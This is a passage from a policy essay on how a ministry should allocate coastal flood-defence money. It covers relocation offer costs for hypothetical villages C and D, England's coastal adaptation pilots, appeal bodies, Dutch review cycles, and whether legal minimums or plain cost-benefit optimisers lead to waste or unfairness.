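The calculation should include the cost of the offer, because it can change the result. If the villagers earn $20,000 each, half of a $40,000 national average, a move costs $120,000 per person under the European model's rule of six times local income. Moving everyone would then cost $30 million for C and $36 million for D, more than the $20 million and $30 million for full defences. The first design looked so cheap partly because it left out what would happen to the 550 people.

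Scattered buyouts at $38,000 per person would cost only $9.5 million and $11.4 million, but that wouldn't pay for a joint move.

England's current help for places it won't defend falls well short of such an offer. The Environment Agency's *Coastal adaptation pilots* describes £30 million for 2026 to 2029, of which £18 million continues projects in East Riding of Yorkshire, Suffolk and Norfolk. The other £12 million is open only to places where the shoreline plan does not, or soon will not, hold the present line. Councils can use it to plan ahead or replace a threatened toilet block, but not to build defences, even temporary ones, and the list of eligible work doesn't include buying or replacing people's homes. The selection method is better, because an expert panel scores the bids, regional committees rank them by local priorities, and the final choice is based on both the scores and the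 rankings.

Residents and their local government should both be able to appeal to a body independent of the ministry and the software supplier. They could appeal because houses were missing, a cost was wrong, a step was skipped or an offer was inadequate. Complaints that the minimum is too low should go to the legislature. The appeal body should rerun the calculation with the corrected figures and publish both results.

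Winning an appeal won't help a community if the ministry has already committed its whole budget. Suppose a survey finds that the tool missed half the houses in C, so that a full defence would bring $24 million in benefits instead of $12 million. The defence is now worth building, but it costs $10 million more than the interim works. To cover such costs, the ministry needs a reserve on top of the $80 million, because taking it from that sum would break the guarantee.

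Some reviews should happen on a fixed schedule. The Dutch evaluate their flood standards every twelve years and their wider water strategies every six. Between evaluations, the standards don't change just because someone updates the discount rate, so places avoid the kind of reversal American applicants went through in 2025. *Delta Program Review Highlights the Need for Additional Measures and Decisions*, from the regional water authority HHNK, reports that the latest six-yearly review, begun in 2023, examined which existing choices still hold and which need adjusting.

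Other reviews should follow events such as a damaging storm, a new flood model that changes a place's result, or a village vote that reverses an earlier one. The ministry also needs early warning that the interim works are nearing their end. Dutch law gives most dikes an alert level as well as a lower limit. Kind describes the reasoning behind such an alert, which comes roughly 20 years before the dike becomes too weak by economic standards, about as long as a large project takes. If the works in C and D last ten years and a replacement takes six to plan and build, the ministry has to choose the replacement by year four.

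### Whether constraints hide waste

Once a minimum is law, officials no longer have to justify each project that meets it, so the cost can grow without anyone asking whether it is still worth paying. In 2023 the Dutch government had set aside €12.6 billion to strengthen its flood defences by 2050, but the ministry expected to need between €15.7 billion and €32.9 billion (NL Times, *Netherlands needs up to €33 billion to shore up flood defenses*, 2023). In September 2026 the Delta Commissioner called for water spending to at least double from about 1% of GDP, and warned that even this wouldn't prevent all the damage (DutchNews, *Netherlands must double water spending, delta commissioner warns*, 2026). Water spending also covers fresh water and other work, so only part of it pays for meeting the legal minimum.

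Contractors can exploit a guarantee as well. A builder that knows the ministry must fund something in D has less reason to keep its price at $10 million.

The Dutch record offers both the best argument for this objection and the best reply to it. The 2008 committee wanted a far more expensive standard but had not weighed its costs against its benefits. A cost-benefit analysis was done later, and Bos and Zwaneveld estimate that it saved €8 billion of investment. Waste is easier to hide when a constraint has no published price, so the tool should recalculate the price every year and the ministry should have to explain any large increase.

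Defining the constraint by its result, such as a maximum risk of death, also helps because planners can then choose the cheapest way to achieve it. The Dutch minimum is first defined this way, but the law turns it into standards for dikes. Jorissen and colleagues note that the other two approaches, safer land use and emergency planning, have no binding standards. ENW maintains that preventing floods is almost always the most efficient approach in the Netherlands. But in a village of 300 people, a shelter and a reliable warning might achieve the same safety for much less.

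Even a well-designed guarantee can lead to spending on something that nobody wants. D's interim works cost $10 million and prevent $5 million of damage. If the residents would rather have the $10 million for a new site, building the works wastes money even though it satisfies the guarantee. The simplest safeguard is to ask the residents which they prefer.

None of this removes the $19 million cost, part of which falls on the owners and workers at the business park. Equity and efficiency conflict in the five-place example, although *Equity Implications of Federal-Local Cost-Sharing in Flood Buyouts* concludes that they need not, and that a better-designed subsidy can sometimes improve both.

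### Whether a plain optimiser would be fairer than politics

Another objection is that politics treats poor places worse than any formula would. Suppose that lobbying diverts the town's $40 million to a beachfront where the benefits are only $45 million. Total net benefit falls from $86 million to $31 million, and the villages still get nothing. An optimiser with a published objective would at least have spent the money on protecting the town. Bos and Zwaneveld argue that cost-benefit analysis has helped limit lobby groups' influence in the Netherlands. They work for the institute that checks such analyses, so they have a stake in the claim, but the rejected tenfold increase supports it.

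American coasts support the objection less than they seem to. The bias towards expensive beachfronts that Young and colleagues criticise comes from a cost-benefit test based on property values, so an optimiser with that test as its objective would reproduce the bias more consistently. Young and colleagues hope that the savings from replacing protection with buyouts on some of those beachfronts would go to residential communities that need more help, but nothing in the objective would send the money there.

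The third design keeps most of the advantages of an open optimiser. The ministry still publishes the plan that maximises net benefit, so anyone can see how the chosen plan differs and how much the difference costs. If a wealthy resort persuades ministers to guarantee its beach, the cost of that guarantee appears in the same table as the cost of the villages' guarantees. The Dutch similarly make their analyses public and have an independent institute check them, but the results don't automatically approve or reject a project.

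A guarantee needs a parliament that will fund it and an appeal body that ministers obey. Where neither exists, officials could promise every village an option and then spend the money on their friends. A simple public ranking that outsiders can recompute might well do more good there, even though it would leave C and D with nothing.
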